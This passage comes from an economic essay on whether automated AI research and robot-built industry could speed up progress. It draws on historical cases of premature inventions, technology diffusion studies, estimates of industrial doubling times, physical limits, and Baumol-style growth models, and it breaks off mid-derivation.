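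No single business has a reason to stop automating. If the workers at ten identical firms spend all their wages equally across the ten, a firm that cuts $100 million of wages by automating loses $10 million of its own sales, and the other nine lose the remaining $90 million. If all ten do the same, each saves $100 million in wages and loses $100 million in sales. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, models this formally and finds that competing firms automate more than is good for them as a group, even though they all foresee the result.

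The example's weak point is its assumption that the firms' owners spend none of the money they save on wages. Whatever a firm stops paying in wages goes to someone else, as profit, lower prices or payment to the AI company. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers get 60 and owners 40. Workers spend everything and owners spend half, so consumers buy 80 and investment has to absorb the other 20. If automation moves 40 of income from workers to owners, consumers buy only 60. Total income is still 100, but investment now has to absorb 40, or sales will fall.

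That is a big shift but a possible one, and the building of data centres is an example of it. Owners who expect automated research to pay off will want to invest. But investors in consumer industries eventually need consumers, and they may hold on to their money if they don't see any. The economy then goes into a recession, as Ford fears. Central banks could lower interest rates and governments could spend more, but both might act too slowly if automation were sudden.

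Falling prices would make up for lost income on some purchases but not others. If automated goods cost a tenth as much, a worker whose income has halved can buy five times as many of them. But the same worker can afford only half as much land in a popular city, because research doesn't make that land cheaper.

In *Robots Are Us* (2015), Seth Benzell, Laurence Kotlikoff and colleagues describe how automation could gradually reduce the money available for investment. In their model, young people save part of their wages, and those savings pay for the next generation's machines. When software replaces workers, the young earn and save less. In some versions of the model, the economy ends up poorer than before unless the government transfers income from those who gained to the young. This result depends on owners being old and spending their wealth before they die. If owners save most of their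 gains instead, automation leaves more money for machines and research.

Businesses and governments can also replace some of the lost customers. According to Khaleej Times, more than half of the 500 largest American companies each paid Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. Governments already buy weapons, roads and a large share of medicines. Finkelstein's study of vaccine trials shows that companies respond to government demand.

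Ford's argument therefore gives more reason to expect a crisis along the way than a permanent end to technological progress. A deep recession during the investment boom would cut off the money for chips, perhaps for years. The market-size studies also suggest that if income stayed concentrated, research would turn towards what owners, companies and governments want. Everyone else would be in the position of the families who need malaria vaccines today. Those families can hardly pay, so governments and charities buy nearly every dose.

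## What do technologies that arrived too early show?

An invention can fail even with willing buyers because something else it needs doesn't exist yet. Engineers have several times designed or built working machines decades before they could be widely used. If this is the normal pattern, automated researchers might mostly produce more inventions that have to wait for power grids, cheaper materials or permission. They would speed technology up much more if ideas have usually been the scarce part.

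### Babbage's Analytical Engine

The English mathematician Charles Babbage began designing the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer, in 1834. According to Swade's *Why we should remember the public announcement of the Difference Engine*, the designs contain nearly every logical feature of a modern digital computer. Babbage never built the engine, but by 1832 he had a working section of a simpler calculator, Difference Engine No. 1.

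The usual explanation for why Babbage never finished the Difference Engine is that Victorian workshops couldn't make the parts precisely enough. The machine needed 25,000 parts, and after eleven years Babbage had only half, according to Times Higher Education's *The building of a time machine*. The Computer History Museum's *A Brief History* puts the cost to the British Treasury at £17,500, the price of 22 new steam locomotives. The government withdrew in 1842, having spent ten times what it had planned.

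Swade, who ran computing at London's Science Museum, disagrees with the usual explanation. His team built a later Babbage calculator, Difference Engine No. 2, from its 1840s drawings. They used modern tools but kept to the precision Babbage could have achieved, and the machine worked. This shows that Victorian parts could have been accurate enough, but not that anyone could have afforded them. Even the modern team took four years instead of one to build a small test section. Babbage's management was also to blame, since he quarrelled with his toolmaker and moved on to new designs before finishing the old ones. Two Swedes, Georg and Edvard Scheutz, did complete a difference engine based on his idea, and the British government bought one, according to the Whipple Museum's *Charles Babbage's Difference Engine*.

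General-purpose computers appeared in the 1940s, more than a century after Babbage's design. By then the telephone and radio industries were mass-producing electrical switches and valves that could replace his gears, and governments at war were willing to pay for the machines. *The Little Engines That Could've*, a history of Babbage's machines, concludes that he had no influence on later computers, which would mean that his early design did not make them arrive any sooner.

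### The electric car

In 1900, American manufacturers built 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars. The electric cars worked well by the standards of the time. Taalbi and Nielsen (2021), in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption*, used data on more than 36,000 American car models from 1895 to 1942. They report in Scientific American that electric cars of the 1910s could travel about 90 miles on a charge and cost more than petrol cars, but not relative to their performance.

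Drivers outside the cities had nowhere to charge early electric cars. Only about one American home in ten had electricity in 1910, and by then petrol cars dominated the market. ECD Online's *Why were early electric cars market failures?* reports a study's estimate that most manufacturers would have chosen electric cars if the grid had spread 15 or 20 years earlier.

That estimate comes from a statistical model of what would have happened under different conditions. The grid also can't be the whole explanation, because nearly every American home had electricity by the mid-1950s, yet electric cars stayed rare for another half-century. Petrol cars had improved in the meantime, and filling stations were widespread.

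Electric cars reached about a fifth of new car sales worldwide in 2024. The biggest change since 1900 was the lithium-ion battery, which stores several times as much energy per kilogram as the lead batteries of that time. Buyers of video cameras, phones and laptops paid for much of its early development. Subsidies and emission rules then helped create a market for cars.

### AT&T's Picturephone

The American telephone company AT&T launched a video telephone service in Pittsburgh in 1970. The picture and sound worked, but each set needed three pairs of wires instead of one, with an amplifier every mile. TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020) gives the price as $150 for installation and $160 a month, with only 30 minutes of calls included in the monthly fee.

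AT&T expected its Picturephone to have 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. After a year there were 33 sets in Pittsburgh, according to Invention and Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, and by July 1974 there were five. The company had spent about $500 million on development.

A video telephone is only useful if other people have one. With 33 sets, 528 pairs of customers could call each other, whereas 100,000 sets would have allowed about five billion. But people disagree about whether a bigger network would have saved the service. BizTech (2017) attributes the failure to its price. NYU's *The PicturePhone* quotes the engineer A. Michael Noll, who wrote in 1992 that the failure had little to do with technology or cost, because most people were satisfied with an ordinary call.

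Video calls became common about 40 years later. By then people owned phones and laptops with cameras, and software could compress the picture enough to send it over an internet connection they already paid for, so an extra video call cost them nothing. The popularity of free video calls suggests that Noll underestimated how much price mattered, though habits had changed too, especially during the Covid-19 pandemic.

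### Concorde

Concorde, a British and French airliner, carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. It did what its designers had promised, but it used about four times as much fuel per passenger as a modern aircraft. Oil prices had roughly quadrupled between its first flight in 1969 and its first commercial service. *Concorde technical feat financial fiasco* (2019) reports that many countries banned it from their airspace because of its sonic boom, which left it mainly with ocean routes.

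Sixteen airlines held options to buy 74 Concordes when the plane first flew, but only the state airlines of Britain and France took any. They bought nine for about £23 million each and received the other five for a token £1 or one franc. Aerospaceweb's *Concorde History* calculates that the two governments recovered £278 million of the £654 million they spent on production, and also had to write off the development costs.

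No airline has offered supersonic travel since 2003. The legal obstacle is weakening, since an American executive order of June 2025 directed the aviation regulator to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land. Boom, an American company, hopes to have an airliner in service around 2029. It will still have to find airlines willing to pay for the extra fuel.

### The Iridium satellite telephone

Engineers at Motorola conceived Iridium in 1987 as a telephone network that would work anywhere on Earth. The 66-satellite system cost more than $5 billion, opened in November 1998 and worked as intended. A handset cost $3,000 and calls cost $3 to $8 a minute, according to the US National Science Foundation.

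Iridium says it needed a million subscribers in its first year. Nine months after the launch it had 62,000 by its own count, or 55,000 according to NYU Stern, and it went bankrupt in August 1999. Blank (2010) points out that when Motorola had the idea, mobile coverage was sparse and handsets cost thousands of dollars. By 1998, business travellers could use a cheap mobile phone in most places they went. Iridium came too late for them, and it might have found more customers if its engineers could have finished it in three years instead of eleven.

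New owners bought the Iridium system for $25 million, about half a percent of what it had cost. They got a two-year government contract worth $72 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Iridium to Relaunch Satellite-Based Mobile Phone Service With New Focus* (2001) reported that they were aiming the service at remote workplaces such as oil rigs. There was enough demand to keep the satellites running, but not enough to repay the original investors.

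A mass market for satellite communication took another two decades to develop. SpaceX's Starlink network had more than nine million customers by the end of 2025. It sells internet access, which few people wanted in 1987, and SpaceX's reusable rockets have made satellites much cheaper to launch.

### Could research have supplied what was missing?

Most of these inventions lacked more than one thing, so some appear twice in the table.

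| What was missing | Invention | Could more research have supplied it? |
|---|---|---|
| Precise manufacture at an affordable price | Analytical Engine | Yes |
| Supporting network | Electric car, Picturephone | Partly, by making the network cheaper to build or easier to do without |
| Cheap energy or materials | Electric car, Concorde | Yes for batteries, much less for jet fuel |
| Buyers | Analytical Engine, Picturephone, Iridium | Only by lowering the price or finding another use |
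| Permission | Concorde | Only by removing the reason for the ban |

Research could therefore have helped at least a little in every case. A quieter sonic boom might persuade a government to change the law, but the government could refuse. A better engine can reduce the fuel Concorde would need, but flying at twice the speed of sound will always take a lot of energy.

The research that helped usually came from another industry. Babbage could not have used valves because the radio industry that made them didn't exist yet, and in 1834 nobody knew that computers would need them. Large numbers of automated researchers could work on many industries' problems at once, which no inventor in these cases could do. They would still have to work out which missing part mattered, and the Picturephone shows that people can disagree about this even decades later.

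### How long do new technologies usually wait?

In *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution*, Adner and Kapoor (2016) avoid picking only failures that suit an argument by studying every new generation of commercial chip-printing machine between 1972 and 2009. All ten were better than the machines they were meant to replace, and the customers knew it. They measured how many years passed between a generation's first sale and when it outsold the old one.

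A chip-printing machine shines light through a mask, which carries the circuit pattern, onto a light-sensitive coating called a resist. Some new machines could use existing masks and resists, but others needed new ones. The old machines also differed in how much they could still be improved.

| Masks and resists for the new machine | Room to improve the old machine | What happened |
|---|---|---|
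| Ready | Little | Four generations took over, in 3 years on average |
| Ready | A lot | One took over in 7 years |
| Not ready | Little | Two never took over |
| Not ready | A lot | Two took over slowly and one never did; the average wait exceeded 11 years |

One of the slow generations used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 248 nanometres. It went on sale in 1988, but the existing resists did not suit it. The number of conference papers about this problem peaked in 1994, and sales rose rapidly as that number fell. Meanwhile, better masks allowed the older machines to print details of 350 nanometres instead of 500, so the new machine had to outperform improved versions of the old technology.

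More researchers could presumably have found the new resist sooner, but they could also have improved the old masks sooner, which would have delayed the switch to new machines. Chips would have improved either way, so the slow replacement of one machine by another is weaker evidence of slow progress than it seems. Adner and Kapoor's sample is also small and comes from an industry with rich customers who were eager to upgrade.

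The waits are longer in energy and consumer products. Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, followed 13 technologies from the first laboratory version to wide use, which they define as 20% of the largest number ever in use. The median time was 32 years. Flat-screen televisions were the fastest at 20 years and cars the slowest at 69. Methods of generating electricity took a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the other products.

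They also divided each wait into the time before the product went on sale and the time after it, and both periods had a median of 18 years. If automated researchers had eliminated the first period, a typical product would still have taken 18 years to spread. Automated researchers might have shortened the second period too, since companies keep improving products and lowering prices after launch. A long wait for permission can also end abruptly. Efficient gas-fired power stations spread through Britain in five years once the government lifted restrictions on burning gas for electricity.

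*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated how long 15 technologies took to reach each of 166 countries. On average, they arrived 45 years after invention, with newer technologies arriving sooner. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended this work to 31 technologies and found that the average delay fell from 50 years for those invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000.

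Part of that fall may appear only because the slowest cases are missing from the recent average, since a technology invented in 2005 can't yet have taken 40 years to reach anyone. But some of it is probably real, because a new app can use phones and networks that people already have, whereas the first telephone needed its own wires. The averages also include many poor countries, so they are a weak guide to how soon a technology becomes useful where it was invented, which matters more for whether it can speed up further research.

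### Factories built for steam

A technology can also spread slowly because its users must first reorganise. The economist Paul David studied the electrification of American factories in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. They did not supply half until the early 1920s.

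A steam-powered factory had one big engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts, which saved little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put them in lighter, single-storey buildings. David found that the spread of these motors could statistically account for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s.

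Owners had a good reason to wait, because their old factories still worked. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $80. A new one could make it for $60, plus $30 to pay for the building, so the owner keeps the old factory until it wears out. If better technology cuts the new factory's running cost to $40, the total is $70 and it pays to replace the old one at once. Faster progress can therefore shorten this kind of wait, provided that someone can build the new factories. (It can also lengthen the wait, if owners expect an even better design next year.)

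### Inventions that came late

Other inventions seem to have come long after people could have made them. In 1817 the German inventor Karl von Drais demonstrated a two-wheeled machine that the rider pushed along with his feet. It was mostly wood, and carpenters had been making wooden wheels for thousands of years. Pedals followed only in the 1860s. If the materials were available all along, the machine came late because nobody had thought of it or nobody had been willing to try it.

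Jason Crawford examined the bicycle's late arrival in *Why Did We Wait So Long for the Bicycle?* (2019). A bicycle that many people would want needed more than wood. The modern design of the 1880s relied on light steel tubes, good chains and ball bearings, and soon on air-filled tyres. Crawford thinks the need for these materials and parts explains some of the delay, but he gives more weight to the economic and cultural conditions that make people try to invent things at all. Automated researchers might help with the second problem, because they could try out odd ideas with little effort.

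The wheeled suitcase may have caught on late because few people wanted one, not because nobody had thought of it. In *Mother of Invention* (2021), the writer Katrine Marçal describes British advertisements from the 1940s for wheels that people could strap to a suitcase. She argues that the idea failed because men thought it unmanly to roll a bag. Department stores also initially turned down Bernard Sadow, an American luggage executive who patented a wheeled suitcase in 1972. If Marçal is right, very few wheeled suitcases would have sold in 1940 even if an AI had invented them then.

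### Simultaneous inventions

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. The list is the best-known evidence that conditions matter more than inventors. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for a telephone on the same day in 1876. If several people reach the same result at about the same time, losing any one of them would hardly have delayed it.

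However, the conditions that made an invention possible often included earlier ideas. Newton and Leibniz both built on decades of work by other mathematicians. More researchers might have completed that work sooner, and then calculus would have arrived sooner too. So the list is good evidence that individual geniuses are replaceable, but much weaker evidence that research as a whole isn't the bottleneck.

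Many inventions can be missed even when others are made by several people at once. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed this in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) by comparing discoveries to apples. If 1,000 blindfolded people each reach for one of 1,000 apples at random, about 184 apples are touched by two people, 61 by three, and 368 by no one. The untouched apples represent missed discoveries. The ratio of doubles to triples is close to the one in a list by the sociologist Robert Merton, which had 179 discoveries made twice and 51 made three times. The fit doesn't prove that discovery works like this, and historians have surely overlooked some of the people who came second or third.

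If discovery works roughly like this, ten times as many pickers would get nearly all 1,000 apples instead of 632, which is only 1.6 times as many. They could get more only if new apples grew, and how quickly that happens depends on whether each discovery makes others possible. The late inventions suggest that automated researchers could start by finding many things people had missed, but they don't show that this would continue.

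### Would automated researchers shorten the waits?

Automated researchers would probably shorten the waits in these cases, but by very different amounts. Finding a new resist for a chip-printing machine or a better battery is a research problem, and thousands of automated researchers could test candidates as fast as laboratories could make them. Laying cables or replacing factories also takes construction work, which crash programmes have sped up only at great expense. However much research was done, governments could still refuse to permit flights, and customers might still not want video calls. The statistical studies of drug markets suggest that inventors would move towards products people could already buy, which would shorten some waits and leave other inventions unused.

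AI software may avoid many of these obstacles, because a software-only loop doesn't need new factories or outside customers. It is closer to a new chip-printing machine that works with existing masks and resists than to an electric car in 1910. The long waits matter more for what automated researchers might invent outside AI, such as new sources of energy.

History gives little help in judging how much shorter the waits could get. Gross and colleagues chose successful technologies, so inventions that are still waiting or have been forgotten don't count towards their median. In the past, the number of researchers also grew alongside factories, power grids and incomes. Nobody has seen research effort rise a hundredfold within a few years while everything else stayed the same, so we can't tell from the historical delays how much time people spent looking for answers and how much they spent building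 things and persuading others to use them.

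## Could automated factories and robots remove the physical limits?

Shortages of chips, electricity and factories last only until someone builds more, and people now do most of the designing and building. If AI systems could design this equipment and control robots that make it, its supply might also begin to accelerate.

### Three loops instead of one

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) describes three ways AI could improve AI. In the software loop, AI writes better algorithms for existing chips. In the chip technology loop, AI does the design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories. The table gives the returns to research (r) for each loop, and the probability that the loop could sustain an acceleration by itself.

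| Loop | r | Chance of sustaining acceleration alone |
|---|---|---|
| Software | around 1 | about 50% |
| Chip technology | about 4 | about 65% |
| Chip production | above 1 | about 80% |

The figure of 4 is based on the past record of computer hardware, where r was about 5. Forethought lowers this to 3 by assuming that thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research. It then doubles r because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, and lowers it to 4 because the easy improvements are running out. The probability is only 65% partly because current chip designs may be close to their physical limits.

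Chip production has the highest probability because it can grow without new discoveries. Doubling the number of robots doubles the number they can build, which puts r at 1, and any improvement in the robots raises r above 1. Scarcer raw materials would lower r, but Forethought expects innovation to offset this, as it has in the past.

When several loops run together, their r values add up, so Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the first two loops combined and 90% for all three. Its probabilities are judgements rather than the output of a model, and they leave out regulation and other human obstacles. The argument also assumes that sites, ore and electricity double along with the robots. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note.

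### How long does an industrial base take to double?

A loop that accelerates can still be slow. Its speed depends on how quickly machines produce more machines:

growth rate = (share of output reinvested) / (value of capital in years of output) − wear

Suppose a country's factories, machines and buildings are worth three years of its output. It reinvests half of what it produces, and 5% of its capital wears out each year. Its capital then grows at a continuously compounded rate of 0.5/3 − 0.05, or 11.7% a year, and doubles in about six years. If automation lets the same capital produce five times as much, the growth rate rises to 78% and the capital doubles in about 11 months.

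| Change to the first case | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 years |
| Nothing wears out | 4.2 years |
| The country reinvests everything | 2.4 years |
| Capital produces twice as much | 2.4 years |
| Capital produces five times as much | 11 months |
| Five times as much, but new capital takes a year to start working | 18 months |

The shorter doubling time therefore comes from the fivefold rise in output per unit of capital. Robots that replaced workers without raising that output would leave the doubling time at six years. They would still matter, because without them the new factories would soon run out of staff.

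Machines can produce more if they run for longer. A factory that operates 40 hours a week could run 4.2 times as long by operating around the clock. Longer hours would add much less output at power stations, which already run day and night.

### Estimates for a whole economy

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to raise physical output in three stages. First, AI directs human workers, perhaps through phones that watch what they do and give advice. Then robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. Finally, extremely small machines build things much faster than large ones can.

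They guess that the first stage could raise output tenfold by bringing average workers and firms up to the level of the best and by moving office workers into manual jobs. That seems high, since the machines stay much the same in this stage and ten times as much output would presumably need a lot more equipment.

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. American manufacturing produces about $1 of value a year for every $2 of physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years, or about one if AI runs the factories better. The other method is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn back its price. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year does so in five months. But that price covers only a small part of the factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for many years. Doubling the number of robots quickly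 would mean paying for new factories much sooner. After allowing for this and for cheaper AI labour, they again get about a year, although they give "a few years" at the end of their appendix.

Neither method follows all the materials back to their source. Building a robot takes steel, making steel takes ore and electricity, and producing those takes more machines. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* (2026), by Damon Binder of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, traces these inputs through 398 American industries using government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. It then calculates which mix of industries could expand fastest if robots and AI did all the work. Machinery, metals and construction dominate that mix.

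If this economy reinvested everything, it would double in 1.2 years with plants running at emergency levels, or in nine months with plants running every hour of the week. Both figures allow for construction time and more expensive mining. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) gives a doubling time of 20 months if people consume half of the output. In the formula above, a 20-month doubling time requires capital to produce roughly two and a half to three times as much as in the six-year case. This gain comes from specialising in capital goods and running plants longer, so it doesn't need new technology.

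Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder with suggesting their first method, so the similar answers support each other less than they seem to. The person who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is.

*The AI industrial explosion, part 3* estimates that going back to older production methods would shorten the doubling time to four to eight months. Since 1947, American industry has replaced workers with expensive machinery. If robot labour were nearly free, an old-fashioned steel mill with many workers and little machinery could be the better choice. The estimate assumes that AI eliminates all the time now spent on regulation and builders match the fastest construction times anyone has achieved.

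Even very productive machines can't double quickly if each new factory takes years to build, and construction time matters more as growth gets faster. In the worked example, a one-year wait before new capital starts working adds one year to the six-year doubling time, an increase of about a sixth. It adds seven months to the 11-month doubling time, an increase of about two-thirds.

The number of robots could grow faster as manufacturers gain experience. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. If that takes three doublings and the first lasts a year, the next three take 9.5, 7.6 and six months. But when they extend the most favourable version of this trend until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth, the doubling time falls below one second. Trends like this clearly stop holding at some point, but nobody knows where.

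### Bombers, solar panels and rats

American aircraft production in the Second World War shows how fast an industry can grow when money is hardly a constraint. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, four doublings in four years. Over the same period, the country's total output rose by only about three-quarters. Aircraft makers took over materials and factories from other industries, and the millions of people unemployed in 1940 were available to work. If every industry had to double, they couldn't all take materials and factories from one another.

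Even in wartime, new factories were slow to build and bring to full production. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in spring 1941 and completed the first bombers there in autumn 1942. The plant did not reach its planned rate of one bomber an hour until 1944.

The energy needed to make solar panels also limits how fast a solar-powered economy can grow. Today's large solar farms take about a year to generate the energy used to build them. At that rate, the economy could grow at a continuous rate of at most 100% a year, so it would need at least about eight months to double.

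*The AI industrial explosion, part 4* examines how far better engineering could shorten this. Today's solar panels contain a lot of material so that they can survive 25 years outdoors, and a panel meant to last one year could be much thinner. A system of these thinner panels, with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, could generate the energy used to build it in about ten days. After allowing for factories and transport, Binder estimates that the system could double in ten days to a month. The design exists only on paper and uses a type of solar cell not yet in large-scale production, so it is better evidence of what physics allows than of what anyone could soon build.

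Davidson and Hadshar also point out that fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, which shows that complex things with brains can copy themselves quickly. But the rats' six weeks don't include the time needed to grow their food, while a robot economy would have to produce everything its robots need. A reader of *The industrial explosion* on LessWrong suggests the example of duckweed, which lives on sunlight and still doubles within days. However, duckweed can only make more duckweed, not other products such as steel.

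### What robots could do in 2026

Factories around the world use more than four million robots, and that number most recently doubled over six years, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Most of these robots are arms that repeat the same weld or movement very precisely. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that manufacturers had produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total by May 2025. Industry estimates for 2025 alone range from roughly 13,000 to 18,000 humanoids.

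Some humanoid robots are already cheap. Binder reports that Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, and that Tesla is aiming for $20,000 for its full-sized Optimus. More capable machines, made in small numbers, can cost over $100,000. But the price hardly affects his result. If robots and computing both cost ten times his central estimate, the economy still doubles in just over two years, even with plants running at their current hours.

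Reliability is a bigger problem. AI-controlled robots can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, but a factory needs them to do such things all day without help. If a robot completes each step correctly 99% of the time, it will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time.

Binder thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons now operate with them. These examples show that a machine can do skilled work when a person controls it, but not that it can do so as quickly and cheaply as a factory worker. Binder also says today's AI is not close to doing everything a human worker can, and his calculations start from the point when it can.

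### Building the first generation

Even with that kind of AI, the economy would at first make plenty of houses, meals and haircuts, but not enough machine tools to build millions of robots. *The AI industrial explosion, part 2* models the shift towards building them, industry by industry, while keeping consumption at today's level or higher. In this scenario, machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a small base. Electricity output takes about four to five years to double, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital, but only about two more years to double again.

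A small group of investors could start the process. In a simpler version of the model, investing 13% of national output in automated industry doubles the economy in about five years. Investing only 0.1% still doubles it in about twelve years, because automated industry keeps reinvesting its own output.

In the main version, there are more than 20 million robots after four years. The article compares this with an Epoch AI estimate that manufacturers could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand surged. About 15,000 were made in 2025, so production would have to double every seven months to reach even the lower figure. In the same estimate, production of more established kinds of robot took 10 to 16 months to double.

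The model may also underestimate delays. In the model, new buildings take about six months to become useful, whereas chip factories and large transformers currently take years. Binder argues that long waits for transformers mostly reflect queues rather than manufacturing time. That is a fair point about a mature robot economy, but the first robot factories would have to wait in the same queues.

In the comments on part 1, one reader suggests chip production would be the main bottleneck. Binder replies that chips are a small share of the capital required, so the economy could compensate for slow chip factories by building more of them. But an input that makes up a small share of costs can still cause a large delay. If the robots need chips that only a few factories can make, extra steel mills won't help. Binder accepts that a bottleneck could be hidden inside one of his larger industries.

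Political restrictions on some materials could delay the first generation of robots. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earth metals, which manufacturers use in the magnets of robot motors. Elon Musk said in April 2025 that Chinese export controls had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot.

### Ores, oil, land and heat

Metals would become more expensive long before they ran out. Average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. When the share of copper halves, miners have to process twice as much rock for each tonne of metal. Part 1 estimates that mining copper would need about 3.3 times as much equipment per tonne in an economy ten times larger. Below about 0.1%, the copper is chemically bound in ordinary rock, and extracting it could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

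Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring and makes up about 8% of the Earth's crust. However, refining a tonne takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity, so the switch would increase demand for power. Since mining is only about 1% of economic output, Binder finds that much higher mining costs would slow growth only a little.

Oil is scarcer, and building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most reserves if methods stayed the same. Switching to solar power, batteries and nuclear energy would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years at present costs.

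*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that cities and other built-up areas cover 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If every new factory needed as much land as today's, that would leave room for about six doublings. But most of the remaining land is farmland, forest or someone's property, so conflicts over it would probably start much earlier.

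Waste heat could become a problem at about the same time, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The world uses about 20 terawatts. If it used 60 times as much, all from nuclear power, the heat would warm the planet about as strongly as the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach that level in six years.

Solar panels on the ground add less heat, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the surface anyway. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now, which is between 11 and 12 doublings. Solar power in space could multiply that by a billion, but only if industry could build and operate there.

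### Would any of the objections prevent explosive growth?

Erdil and Besiroglu define "explosive growth" as world output rising by more than 30% in a year. They consider nine objections to the idea that AI could cause this. The table shows six of them.

| Objection | Their main reply | Would it block explosive growth? |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | A lasting worldwide agreement would be hard to keep | Unlikely |
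| Land, energy or capital runs short | Output could grow about a hundredfold first | Unlikely |
| AI takes over jobs too slowly | Full automation would probably take 40 years at most | Unlikely |
| People can't trust AI with some tasks | AI would have to stay out of a large share of the economy | Unlikely |
| Research is harder than expected | More AI workers could raise output without new ideas | Very unlikely |
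| Official statistics miss the growth | Past estimates of output have not been consistently too low | Unlikely |

For capital, they compare the 30% threshold with China's growth, which averaged about 10% a year over a sustained period and peaked at about 15%. They think AI could plausibly help double that peak. But China was copying factories and methods that richer countries already had, and it could move hundreds of millions of workers from farms to cities.

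They also use history to estimate the chance of an unexpected bottleneck. Economic growth became roughly 30 times faster after the invention of farming, until slower population growth held it back. Treating that as one bottleneck per thirtyfold acceleration, they calculate a 40% chance of another before growth becomes ten times faster. One historical case is weak evidence for any percentage, and they settle on a much lower probability after looking at land, energy and capital separately.

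On regulation, they point to Britain's attempts to keep its industrial technology at home. Britain banned skilled workers from emigrating and restricted exports of machinery, but smugglers got both out, and it gave up the bans by the 1840s. Binder similarly expects robot factories to move to whichever country allows them. A permanent worldwide ban therefore looks doubtful. But these arguments apply much less to permits for individual mines, power lines and factories, which could add years to each round of construction even in a country that wanted the robots.

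If each of the six objections had a 15% chance of being right and they were independent, there would be a 62% chance that at least one blocked explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against combining them this way, because several depend on how easily the economy can work around tasks that AI can't do. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even.

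## What do growth models predict when some tasks stay slow?

Several of the objections that Erdil and Besiroglu consider depend on how well an economy can perform when AI can't do a few of its tasks. Economists can calculate this by treating output as the result of many tasks, some of which improve quickly and some slowly. Two calculations from 2026 produce results decades apart. In one, the American economy may still be growing by only 2.5% a year in 2075, while in the other, growth becomes infinite within six years once AI does all software research.

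### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol pointed out that a string quartet still takes four musicians and as many minutes to play as when it was written. Musicians' pay had risen anyway, because they would otherwise have left for industries where each worker produced more every year. Concerts therefore became more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Activities that improve slowly take up a growing share of spending because everything else gets cheaper.

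Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) applied the idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, output requires many complementary tasks. Machines take over some of them and people do the rest. They conclude that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve", however good the economy becomes at other things.

Suppose a hospital stay includes $500 of laboratory tests and $500 of nursing. If machines make the tests ten times cheaper, the stay costs $550, and nursing is 91% of the bill. Making the tests ten times cheaper again saves only another $45, and making them free would save $5 more.

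*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a real example. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists than there were then, and they earn more. According to Jones, this is because radiologists do more than read scans, and the rest of their work still needs them. Charles Jones also introduced the standard research equation and is one of the three economists behind the 2017 model.

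The 2017 model also suggests why a century of automation has not made growth faster. When machines take over a task, the machines' owners receive a larger share of national income. But as the machines improve, the tasks they already do get cheaper, which reduces that share. As BBVA OpenMind explains, growth can stay constant if the two effects cancel out. Runaway growth is possible only if machines take over every task, in research as well as in production.

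### What would infinite productivity be worth?

The same model gives a formula for the most that AI could add by transforming one part of the economy. Divide all tasks into those that AI will make infinitely productive (F) and those that stay as they are (S). Output Y is then:

Y^ρ = aF^ρ + (1−a)S^ρ

Here a is the weight of the first group, and ρ is (σ−1)/σ, as in the formula for research input. In a competitive market, the first group's share of total cost is s = aF^ρ/Y^ρ, so the second group's term, (1−a)S^ρ, equals (1−s)Y^ρ. When σ is below 1, F^ρ falls to zero as F becomes infinite. Only the second group's term is left:

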